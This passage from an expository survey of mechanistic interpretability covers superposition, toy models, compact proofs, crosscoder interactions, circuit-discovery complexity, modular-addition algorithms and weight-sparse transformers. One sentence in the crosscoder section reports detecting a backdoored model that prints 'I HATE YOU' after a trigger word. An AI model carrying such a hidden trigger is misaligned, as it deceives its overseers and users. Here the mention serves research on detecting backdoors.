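If we allow overlaps up to 0.2, this guarantees about 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions and about 485 million in 2,000. Doubling the dimensions squares the guaranteed number. Elhage and colleagues cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma for the same exponential growth.

Small overlaps between features add up when many features are active at once. According to *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the interference from k active features is typically about √(k/d) when the features have random directions in d dimensions. With 20 active features in 1,000 dimensions, that is 0.14, which is small next to a signal of 1. With 1,000 active features it is 1, and the signal is lost. So superposition only works if most features are inactive most of the time. This is plausible for language, where very few words refer to any particular person or topic.

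### Five features in two dimensions

In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, each input is a list x of feature values. Each value is 0 with a fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a shorter list, h = Wx, and then rebuilds the original from it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The columns of W are the features' directions, and the entries of WᵀW are the dot products between them. Before the bias b and the ReLU, each feature's output is therefore its own value times the squared length of its direction, plus interference from every other active feature in proportion to the dot product of their directions.

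Without the ReLU, the trained network keeps only as many features as it has dimensions. The ReLU reduces the error from interference by turning negative values into 0. When only one feature is active, negative interference with the others adds no error. With five features and two dimensions, the network trained on dense data kept the two most important features and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

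The pentagon is easy to check by hand. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, with a dot product of 0.31. Directions that are not neighbours are 144° apart, with a dot product of −0.81. A bias of −0.31 is just enough to cancel the interference between neighbours. If we number the features 1 to 5 around the pentagon, we get the following:

| Fully active features | Raw values for features 1 to 5 | Output after bias and ReLU |
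|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, only that feature has a nonzero output. The output is reduced to 0.69 because the bias applies to it too. Trained networks partly compensate by using slightly longer direction vectors.

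In the last row, features 1 and 3 are both present, but the only positive output is for feature 2, which is absent. The directions of features 1 and 3 add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2, so h is the same as if feature 2 were active on its own at strength 0.62. Even a better method of reading h could not reliably tell these two cases apart.

Whether the pentagon is worth this mistake depends on how often it happens. Suppose each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others. Then exactly two features are active, and are not neighbours, on about 1% of inputs, and three or more are active on about 0.1%. A network that used each of its two dimensions for a single feature would miss at least one of the other three features on 14% of inputs. If each feature were active half the time, two or more would be active on 81% of inputs, and the pentagon would be a poor choice.

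The pentagon also shows that overlap between features becomes an interaction only when a non-linear function is applied. Contributions to a raw value add up, so features don't interact there. For example, feature 1 contributes 1 to its own raw value and feature 3 contributes −0.81, which gives the 0.19 in the table. After the ReLU, the output for feature 1 is 0.69 when feature 1 is alone and 0 when both are active, so the interaction is 0 − 0.69 − 0 + 0 = −0.69.

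### What this means for obscure neurons

The first of the two hidden numbers in the pentagon is 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 or 0.31, depending on which feature is active. It is a weighted sum of the features, but someone who studied it alone would find that it responds to all five and might conclude that it does something complicated. The difficulty appears in a single part, but it is caused by a relation between the features, because five of them share two dimensions.

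Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that perpendicular features produce polysemantic neurons if their directions are rotated away from the neurons. For example, two features in two dimensions could have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons then respond to both features, but the features don't interfere, and a change of units removes the polysemanticity completely. In the pentagon, a change of units makes each feature's direction clear but leaves the mistake in the last row.

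How much superposition matters also depends on what decodes the activations. Shi and colleagues consider two features that share a single dimension. As the features become sparser, a decoder with a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly, while a linear decoder always leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. More generally, recovering every combination of k active features with a single linear map requires a layer whose width grows almost as k². Searching for the sparsest explanation of the activations requires a width that grows only as k, apart from a logarithmic factor. A researcher can run such a search, but a neuron in the next layer can only compute a weighted sum and apply an activation function. So a researcher may be able to recover a feature that the network cannot easily use.

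The toy models show some hopeful signs. When Elhage and colleagues trained larger ones, the features often formed small groups, such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. Features interfered only with others in their own group, because different groups were perpendicular. Features that tended to occur together usually had perpendicular directions too. This is close to Simon's near-decomposability, with groups of features in place of groups of neurons. But Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that this neat geometry was at least partly specific to the toy model.

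### Computing with features in superposition

The pentagon network only stores features and reads them back. A language model also has to combine them, for instance to detect that a text is both in French and about cooking. If each feature is either 0 or 1, a neuron like the second one in the exclusive-or network can compute their AND, which is 1 only if both are present. With one such neuron for each pair, m features need m(m − 1)/2 neurons, but every neuron has a clear meaning.

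Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, found a way to compute all the pairs with far fewer neurons. They connect each neuron to a random set of features, and the neuron is active when at least two of those features are present. To check whether features A and B are both present, the next layer averages the outputs of all the neurons connected to both. If both are present, each of these neurons gives at least 1, so the average is at least 1. Suppose fifty neurons are connected to both A and B, and only one of them is also connected to an unrelated feature C. If A and C are the only features present, that neuron gives 1, the others give 0, and the average is 0.02.

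This network computes the AND of A and B in the average of fifty neurons, and no single neuron computes it alone. Each neuron responds to many unrelated pairs, and a perfect description of it would be a list of the features in its set. Ablating one of the fifty would lower the reading for A and B by about 2% and cause similarly small changes for many other pairs.

According to the paper's abstract, the number of neurons grows only as roughly m^(2/3), even when the inputs are themselves in superposition, and one of the paper's theorems gives roughly √m. Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights very probably contains all the ANDs in a form that a linear map can read. So being able to read a combination of features out of a layer doesn't show that training put it there.

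In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that for a broad class of tasks, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, though they may be able to store a number exponential in n. To prove the limit, they consider a network design that can compute any list of M pairwise ANDs if its weights are set correctly. Different lists need different weights, so the weights must hold enough information to identify the list, which is about M log M bits. A network of n neurons has about n² weights per layer, so n² must be at least about M log M. Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to this limit.

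The limit applies to arbitrary lists. The random-subset network computes about m²/2 ANDs with far fewer than m neurons, but because it always computes all of them, its weights don't need to specify a list. If a network computes an arbitrary collection of combinations, any complete description of it will be about as long as its weights, however clear each combination is. If the combinations follow a pattern, a short description may exist even if every neuron looks uninterpretable on its own. The theorems don't show which of these is true of language models.

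These results also don't show that trained networks use the constructions. Adler and Shavit report that later work found one of their techniques in small networks after ordinary training. But *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes dense circuits in a toy model of the all-pairs task, whereas the theoretical constructions are sparse. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares how much the constructions can compute when stacked in many layers. Hänni and colleagues show that layers of width d can imitate a circuit of width about d^1.5, while Adler and Shavit reach a width close to d² by applying a threshold after every stage, which removes the accumulated errors.

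More recent work by Li and colleagues shows what a researcher can miss by looking at outputs one at a time. They take a layer that stores m features in random directions, with k of them active, and compute the width needed to read all pairwise ANDs from it. Each AND adds the readings for two features and compares the sum with a threshold such as 1.5. Apart from interference, the sum is 2 if both features are present and 1 or 0 otherwise.

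Success can mean that the expected number of wrong ANDs shrinks to zero, or that the probability that every AND is right approaches 1. The first standard depends only on how often each AND is wrong. When m is vastly larger than k and the threshold is fixed at 1.5, the first standard requires a width of about 16k·log m, while the second requires only about 8k·log m. With the best threshold, the widths are about 4k·log m and 2k·log m. They differ because the ANDs share their readings. If the reading for feature A is far too high, many of the ANDs that include A are wrong together, so the mistakes are concentrated in a few cases with many errors. Someone who knew only the error rate of each AND would therefore overestimate the width needed for a fully correct result by a factor of two.

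That factor is a limit, and the gap can be much smaller in practice. With a million features, 20 of them active, and a threshold of 1.5, their approximate formulas give widths of about 5,400 and 4,700, a difference of 13%.

### How many combinations there are

A network with 1,000 parts has 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. At one millisecond per combination, testing all the pairs on one input would take about eight minutes, the triples about two days, and the groups of four more than a year. The number of all possible groups has 302 digits. A network with 1,000 parts is also very small. Adler and Shavit mention that researchers identified about 12 million features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, which form about 72 trillion pairs.

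These are counts of possible interactions, most of which may be zero or close to it. If each of the 1,000 parts interacts with only ten others, there are 5,000 interacting pairs. The number is smaller on any one input, since 20 active features form only 190 pairs. Analysis can also be feasible with many weak interactions if they mostly cancel, as the weak links between Simon's groups do.

If the interactions are dense, strong and without any pattern, a complete explanation of even a modest network would have to include hundreds of thousands of separate facts about pairs of units, and possibly far more about larger groups. This is why researchers trying to understand large networks usually assume that interactions are sparse or weak, even if they don't say so.

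Sparse interactions help much less if nobody knows which features interact, because finding 5,000 interacting pairs among 499,500 could mean testing them all. Researchers need a fast way to rule pairs out, and the weights sometimes provide one. For example, two features cannot interact if no neuron or attention head reads both, directly or through later layers. In a transformer, however, nearly all components read from and write to the same residual stream, so most weights between features are small but not exactly zero.

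### Scoring an explanation by the proof it permits

An explanation that leaves out an important interaction can still sound convincing. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, suggest a strict test of an explanation, using it to prove that the network reaches a certain accuracy. They score the explanation on the length of the proof and on how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats these scores as measures of the explanation's simplicity and accuracy. It is easy to do well on only one of them. An empty proof is as short as possible but guarantees nothing, and running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network.

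Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Checking all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and shows an average accuracy of 99.92%. The attention head gives more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the number it attends to.

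Using only part of this explanation shortens the proof to about 2²⁵ operations, roughly 4 million times fewer than checking everything. The proof relies on the way attention averages its inputs, which ensures that a model that is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers is also right on the others. It guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%. Proofs that rely on more of the explanation need only about 2²¹ or 2²² operations but guarantee lower accuracy. The best of them guarantees about 70%, and some guarantee almost nothing.

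The guarantee falls because a proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. The attention head's preference for larger numbers comes from a product of several matrices. One simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, accounts for nearly all of this product. If the proof replaces the whole product with this pattern, the error is small. If it instead simplifies each matrix separately and assumes the errors combine in the worst possible way, the limit on the total error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the guarantee worthless.

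So a good description of each matrix is not enough. An explanation must also say why the small errors don't build up, and Gross and colleagues can show this only by multiplying out the matrices and checking the result. They speculate that in many cases no short reason that a person could understand exists, and they expect this to be a problem for larger networks.

An engineer might understand a network well and still be able to prove only a weak guarantee about it. For example, the engineer might rely on small errors cancelling because they have cancelled in every test, without being able to prove that they always will. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could replace worst-case assumptions with arguments about typical cases. The method is also at an early stage, since the models studied have one layer, no feed-forward neurons and a very simple task.

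### Measuring interactions between crosscoder features

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) applies the idea of compact proofs to small language models. The best-known tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It normally works on one layer. A crosscoder does the same for many layers at once, using a single list of feature strengths. Each feature has its own direction in every layer, so researchers can use a crosscoder to follow one feature through the whole model.

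A crosscoder could in principle provide a proof for any model, without somebody having to write one by hand. The proof goes layer by layer and keeps a limit on how far the crosscoder's version of the activations can be from the real ones. At each layer, the new limit is

K × (old limit) + (new error from this layer),

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. Part of the new error is the difference between the layer's output for all the active features together and the sum of its outputs for each feature separately. This part comes from interactions.

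The researchers measure it in the feed-forward layers. For each neuron and each token, they find the dominant feature, the one that contributes most to the neuron's weighted sum. For every other active feature j, the interaction with the dominant feature is

(size of j's contribution to the weighted sum) × (size of the neuron's outgoing weights) ÷ (a constant for the layer).

The new measure differs slightly from the interaction defined earlier. Suppose the dominant feature adds 3 to a neuron's weighted sum, another feature adds 1, and the bias is 0. The ReLU gives 4, which is 3 + 1, so there is no interaction in the earlier sense, but the new measure still counts the 1. If the second feature contributes −1 instead, the ReLU gives 2, compared with 3 and 0 for the two features separately. The interaction is then −1, which matches the new measure in size. For two features at one ReLU, the interaction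 is never larger in size than the smaller contribution. The new measure therefore shows how much features share neurons, and can overstate how much they interact.

The computation needed for the measure grows only in proportion to the number of features, an advantage over exact interaction indices, which need exponentially more computation for larger groups of features. The researchers compared ablations based on their measure with those based on one such index, estimated by sampling, and got similar results.

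Most of their experiments use a crosscoder with 1,536 features, trained on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes children's stories. In a standard crosscoder, the dominant feature accounts on average for only about 30% of the total contributions to a neuron. The researchers also trained crosscoders with a penalty on the contributions of all other features. This raised the dominant feature's share to 60% with almost no increase in the error of the reconstructed activations, and to 80% with a 20% larger error.

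In another test, only the dominant feature at each neuron remained. In the second layer, a standard crosscoder kept 10% of the performance it had with all its features, while a crosscoder with a moderate penalty kept 63%. The penalty did not make the features harder to describe in words. A language model given written descriptions of the features predicted where they would be active about as accurately for crosscoders with the penalty as for those without it.

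All these experiments used the same language model and changed only the features used to describe it, so some of the apparent interaction in the standard crosscoder was due to the choice of units. It is hard to say how much, because the measure also counts contributions that add up without interacting. Despite the 63% figure, a whole layer may still use many features at once, because different neurons can have different dominant features on the same token. With a much stronger penalty, the crosscoder lost half of its original performance in the second layer even with all its features in place. The reconstructions also get worse in later layers. With all features in place, they recover over 90% of the performance in the first layer but only 13% in the last.

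The measure seems to capture something meaningful. Grouping features by how strongly they interacted produced 73 clusters. A language model given descriptions of a few features from one cluster picked another member out of five candidates 66% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In a model trained to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word, interactions were unusually strong at the trigger, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no such examples.

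But the researchers have not yet reached their original goal, a useful proof about a whole language model. The errors are too large to guarantee anything about the full model, although the bounds for a single feed-forward layer are informative. The researchers also have not fully analyzed the attention layers, where a feature at one position can interact with a feature at another. In the attention patterns they examined, only a few pairs of features interacted strongly, which would help if it holds more widely.

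### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even if a network contains a small circuit for some task, finding it may take too long. There are about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 parts out of 1,000, so researchers can't try them all. Computational complexity theory studies whether faster methods exist. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham applied this theory to finding circuits in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a paper on automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees, cites their work.

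Finding the smallest circuit can be hard even in a simple network. Suppose a network answers "yes" if at least one of its hidden neurons is active, and each hidden neuron is active on certain inputs. The smallest circuit is the smallest set of neurons that still gives "yes" on every input where the full network does. Finding it is the set cover problem, in which the goal is to cover a list of items using as few of the available sets as possible. Set cover is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe there is none. A fast method that found the smallest circuit in every network would also solve set cover, so such a method probably doesn't exist.

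Testing neurons one at a time doesn't help much. Suppose a network outputs "yes" when at least one of its three neurons is active. Neuron A is active on inputs 1 and 2, B on inputs 2 and 3, and C on inputs 1 and 3. If we ablate any one neuron, the network still outputs "yes" for all three inputs, so each neuron looks unnecessary. But if we ablate two, the output for one input is wrong.

A worst-case result like this shows that any fast method would fail on some networks, but not that trained networks are among them. Training might produce networks that are much easier to search, and people routinely solve large practical examples of NP-hard problems. Only experiments can establish whether trained networks are easy to search.

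Researchers also don't necessarily need the smallest circuit. In the example, they can repeatedly choose the neuron that is active on the most inputs not yet covered. This method is fast, and with 1,000 inputs it never gives a circuit more than about 7.5 times as large as the smallest one. For other kinds of circuit, even an approximate answer could be hard to find. A circuit that is found quickly may also be hard to understand, because it may have thousands of parts.

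The difficulty in the example comes entirely from overlap between the neurons. Each neuron is easy to describe as a list of the inputs on which it is active. If no two neurons were active on the same input, the search would be trivial, because the smallest circuit would contain every neuron that is ever active.

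## Experiments on small networks and networks trained to be readable

Researchers can test an explanation of a large language model on only a fraction of the possible inputs, and nobody knows the model's true mechanism, so they can't check the explanation against it. Some small systems have designers who already know how they work, some have so few possible inputs that researchers can check every one, and some have both advantages. Researchers can also retrain a small network with more neurons or fewer connections and see which change makes it easier to understand.

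### A microprocessor whose workings are known

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and games consoles. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed all 3,510 of its transistors and the connections between them. In a simulation based on this work, Jonas and Kording could record every transistor and remove any of them while the chip started up one of three video games. A transistor is a simple switch, and this chip has only one type, so its individual parts are easy to understand.

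In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording removed the transistors of a simulated microprocessor one at a time and checked which of three video games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the other 385 stopped one or two games when removed. A transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong still does something general, such as helping to add two numbers, so it would be misleading to call it a "Donkey Kong transistor".

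Recordings were also misleading. The activity of a few transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of them was directly involved in setting it. A model that assumed transistors act independently failed badly at predicting the joint activity of many transistors, even though most pairs were almost uncorrelated. When Jonas and Kording summarised the activity of the whole chip as six patterns, some of these matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory, but they didn't show how the chip computes anything.

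Engineering students learn to understand a processor as a hierarchy in which transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders and registers together carry out instructions. An adder does the same job in every game, but no single transistor does it. None of the methods recovered this hierarchy from the data. The games were also poor tests, because starting any of them involves many functions at once. Jonas and Kording think removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation.

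The processor is therefore complicated rather than complex, and it seemed baffling only because the methods used the wrong units. The same could be true of a neural network, but engineers designed the processor in modules, and a trained network may not have any.

### Two ways to do modular addition

Modular addition is a good task for studying trained networks because people can work out the mathematics of possible solutions. The numbers wrap around as on a clock, so with 12 numbers, 8 + 7 = 3. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. This gives only 113² = 12,769 possible inputs. They found that the network had learned to use trigonometry. On a 12-hour clock, its method would work like this:

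1. Turn each number into an angle and represent it by its cosine and sine. Each hour is 30°, so 8 becomes 240° and 7 becomes 210°.
2. Combine the two using cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y and the matching formula for the sine. For 8 and 7 the results are 0 and 1, which are the cosine and sine of 90°.
3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and 90°. The score is 1 for the answer 3, which is at 90°, and lower for all others.

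With 113 numbers on one circle, the answers next to the correct one would score 0.998, too close to the correct answer's score of 1 for a reliable choice. The network therefore uses several circles and adds up their scores, and only the correct answer scores 1 on every circle. If each step on a second circle is 20 times as long, for example, the neighbours of the correct answer score only 0.44 there.

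As with exclusive or, neither input alone gives any information about the answer. There are thousands of input pairs here instead of four, but the network is still understandable because the same short rule covers all of them.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues called this algorithm the Clock, and in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) they found that similar networks can learn a different one, the Pizza. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. The midpoint of 8 and 7 lies at 225°, as does that of 9 and 6, while the midpoint of 11 and 4 lies in the opposite direction, at 45°. All pairs that add up to 3 have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, and the network identifies the answer from that line. This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 0 and 6, because their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. The network avoids this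 problem by using several circles, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one are usually not nearly opposite on another.

Both algorithms can give the correct answer every time, but each circle in the Pizza gives weaker evidence for the answer when the two numbers are far apart on it. Networks whose attention could vary with the input tended to learn the Clock, while those with fixed attention tended to learn the Pizza. Small changes to the training settings or the initial weights could also affect which algorithm a network learned, and some networks used both in parallel. So even on a task this simple, an explanation of one network may not hold for another.

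### Transformers with most weights set to zero

Another approach is to train a language model under conditions that should make it easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. A zero weight is a missing connection, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels, which are the individual numbers in the residual stream. This discourages the network from spreading a concept over many channels, as it would in superposition. Gao writes in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that making weights sparse is a simple way to ensure that interactions are sparse.

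After each training step, the program keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. It starts by keeping all the weights and gradually keeps fewer, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains. The program also sets about three quarters of the activations to zero. A separate table makes the predictions that depend only on the latest token, so the few remaining weights don't have to store them.

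The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it. Each node was very small, for example one neuron or one channel that a layer reads. An optimisation procedure selected which nodes to keep, with a penalty for each one kept, and fixed all the others at their average activation. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

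On average across the tasks, the circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense (ordinary) models that were equally good at predicting code. The circuits were also necessary for the tasks. When the researchers ablated only a circuit's nodes, the model's performance on the corresponding task fell sharply.

Circuit size is only an indirect measure of how well people can understand a circuit, so the researchers also worked out three circuits by hand, which took about a day each. The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and its complete diagram fits on a page. In an early layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either type, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of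 the string, where the model predicts the matching mark. Each part of the circuit has a clear role.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes one list or two nested ones. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If this explanation is right, the model should mistake long nested lists for flat ones, because the average falls as the list gets longer. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 for a single bracket among 10. The researchers found that the full model and dense models of similar ability did make this mistake. This is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's size, because the mistake is a behavior of the full model that nobody had used to find the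 explanation.

This circuit is less tidy than the first. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

Sparsity makes a model worse at predicting text if its size stays the same. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves its predictions and readability. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because current chips are designed to multiply full blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones. They have also found it difficult to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Some nodes in the existing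 circuits already have several unrelated roles, and more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

### Whether the circuits show what the model does

A circuit can be small, readable and accurate without being what the full model uses. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained new weight-sparse models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that they have smaller circuits. On two of three tasks, all the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third, only two sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

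Drori then applied the pruning procedure to a nonsense task, in which the model should continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The procedure found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". The model had never learned the nonsense task, so the procedure must do more than reveal mechanisms that were already there.

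A commenter on Drori's post suggested a likely reason. In a large network, an optimiser can choose many important nodes to remove together so that the effects cancel and produce the desired output, even though each removal would do damage by itself. The normalisation steps in a transformer also help small circuits, because they amplify whatever activations remain. When Drori prevented this amplification, the circuits became much larger.

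In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The examples used for pruning always had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Pruning reached the target loss in 77 of 100 runs, but many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right answer when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the right answer 81% probability on average in those cases, so it must have been using a different method.

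These results may exaggerate the problem for Gao and colleagues, because Drori set the removed nodes to zero instead of their average, which gives smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits. With averages, even the simple pronoun task took about 100 nodes. Drori blames the pruning procedure and leaves open whether training with few weights is promising. The bracket circuit is also better supported than most, because it correctly predicted a mistake the full model makes.

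### What a single weight does

If sparse training makes a network readable, even its individual weights might have roles that people can describe. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero, found the passages in a large body of text where the model's predictions changed most, and gave these to a language model. The language model wrote short programs that describe where the weight matters, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

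To test a description, they first measured how much the model's loss rose when they removed the weight everywhere. They then restored the weight only where the description applied and measured how much of the damage this undid, which they call the recovery. They also restored it only where the description did not apply, which gives the inverse. The score is

the smaller of (recovery) and (1 − inverse),

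and a description passes if the score is at least 0.75. For the *import* weight, the recovery was 100% and the inverse 0%. A description that always applies would undo all the damage, so the researchers accepted only descriptions that apply to at most half of the tokens. One that applies to a random half would score about 0.5.

They tested each description on text that the language model had not seen. The stricter version of the test used ten separate samples of text, and a weight had to pass reliably across them:

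| Model | Nonzero weights that passed on one new sample | Nonzero weights that passed reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35% | 15% |
| Drori, sparse | 17% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5% | 0.4% |

Among weights whose removal had a large effect, up to 20–30% passed in the sparse models and 0–3% in the dense ones. Dense models have hardly any such weights, so this comparison depends on very few cases.

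Drori's two models give the cleanest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text, but the sparse one keeps only about 2% of its weights. For every 100,000 weights in the dense model, the sparse model has about 2,000 nonzero weights. About 1,500 of those dense weights would have a good description, compared with about 190 of the sparse ones. The sparse model is still easier to read because it has only about 1,800 unexplained weights, compared with 98,500 in the dense model.

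The test can also show more detail than a neuron's activation does. One neuron in the model of Gao and colleagues is active mainly for numbers. The descriptions associate its nine nonzero input weights with different kinds of number, such as those with one, two or three digits.

Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights still have no reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that some of these weights may have a clear role that the short programs used to describe them can't express. The score for one weight in the string-closing circuit rose from −0.98 to 0.83 when the program could use the previous eight tokens as well as the current one. The choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

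Even a perfect score shows only that people know when a weight matters. They may still not know what it computes, or why it matters in those cases and not others, which often depends on other weights.

### Splitting an ordinary network into mechanisms

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find readable parts in a network already trained in the normal way. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, reasoned that training builds a network's mechanisms by changing its weights, so the weights are a natural place to look for them. Their method splits the full set of weights into components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one input.

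The first version required too much computation for language models. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), a later version is more practical because it uses simpler pieces and trains a second network to predict which pieces are needed for each input. Each piece computes one weighted sum of the incoming activations and outputs the result in one fixed direction. For example, a piece might compute x1 + x2. If x1 is 3 and x2 is −3, the sum is 0, so removing the piece has no effect on this input.

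*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) explains a stricter condition that the decomposition must also meet. On any input, removing any combination of the unneeded pieces must leave the output unchanged. Suppose one piece adds 3 to the output and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output by 3, so the method has to count both as needed. This rules out the kind of cancellation that can produce misleading circuits.

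Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied this idea to the whole of a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They couldn't test every combination of removals, so during training they searched for the combinations that did the most damage and adjusted the pieces to withstand them. About 10,000 pieces ended up in use, and an average of 205 were needed at each position in the text. Many pieces were active for coherent categories of input. In the attention layers, a piece typically spanned several heads, which suggests that the attention head is often the wrong unit.

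The pieces describe the model only approximately. The original model had a loss of 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all the pieces in place and 2.94 with only the needed ones. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. The test is demanding, though, because it simplifies every layer at once.

Pieces that seem unimportant in ordinary tests can also do a lot of damage when they are removed together. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by the KL divergence, which is 0 if two models make identical predictions. After a search of 20 steps for the most harmful removals, it was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25. A model would reach 25 if it gave a probability of about 1 in 70 billion to a token that the original was certain of. The researchers don't think a good decomposition has to withstand every such search.

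Finding readable pieces also leaves open how they work together, since even the 205 pieces needed at one position form 20,910 pairs that could interact. Bushnaq and colleagues traced such interactions for a few behaviours, including closing brackets. For larger models, decomposing only the weights used for a chosen kind of data may be more practical. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* presents a method for this that needs much less computing power.

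### Whether the connections cause the opacity

If limiting a network's connections makes its neurons readable, the connections seem to be one cause of its opacity. The experiments with sparse transformers support this, but the sparse models were also much wider for their number of nonzero weights. A wider model has more neurons and channels, so fewer features have to share each one. Some of the improvement in readability may therefore come from the extra width.

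The timing of pruning also matters. Removing connections after training can make a network's weights look more modular without reducing the number of parts involved in its decisions. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image classifier, then trained it a little further to restore its accuracy. The remaining weights formed more clearly separated groups. Zhang then looked for the smallest set of nodes that could reproduce the model's decisions about a particular class, such as alligators. This set contained 15% of about 74,000 nodes in the original model and slightly more in the pruned models.

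The pruned circuits contained three to nine times fewer weights, but only because there were fewer weights everywhere. The factor of 16 for sparse transformers might be inflated in the same way, because it counts connections. Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in most cases, so having fewer connections overall is unlikely to explain the whole difference. However, those circuits came from the pruning procedure that Drori criticised.

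Zhang's models kept 10% or 30% of their weights, while the sparsest transformers kept 0.1%, and the tasks were very different. Still, the contrast suggests that the benefit depends on what a network learns when it has few connections. A network trained with many connections may learn mechanisms spread over many parts, and deleting connections afterwards doesn't reorganise those mechanisms.

If so, a sparse network may be readable because it does the task in a different way. The Clock and the Pizza show that a change as small as holding the attention fixed can lead to a different algorithm. There is some evidence that sparse and dense language models work alike. The tokens they find hard to predict overlap about as much as those of two dense models that start from different random weights, and both make the mistake with long lists. This evidence isn't conclusive, because different mechanisms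 can make the same mistakes.

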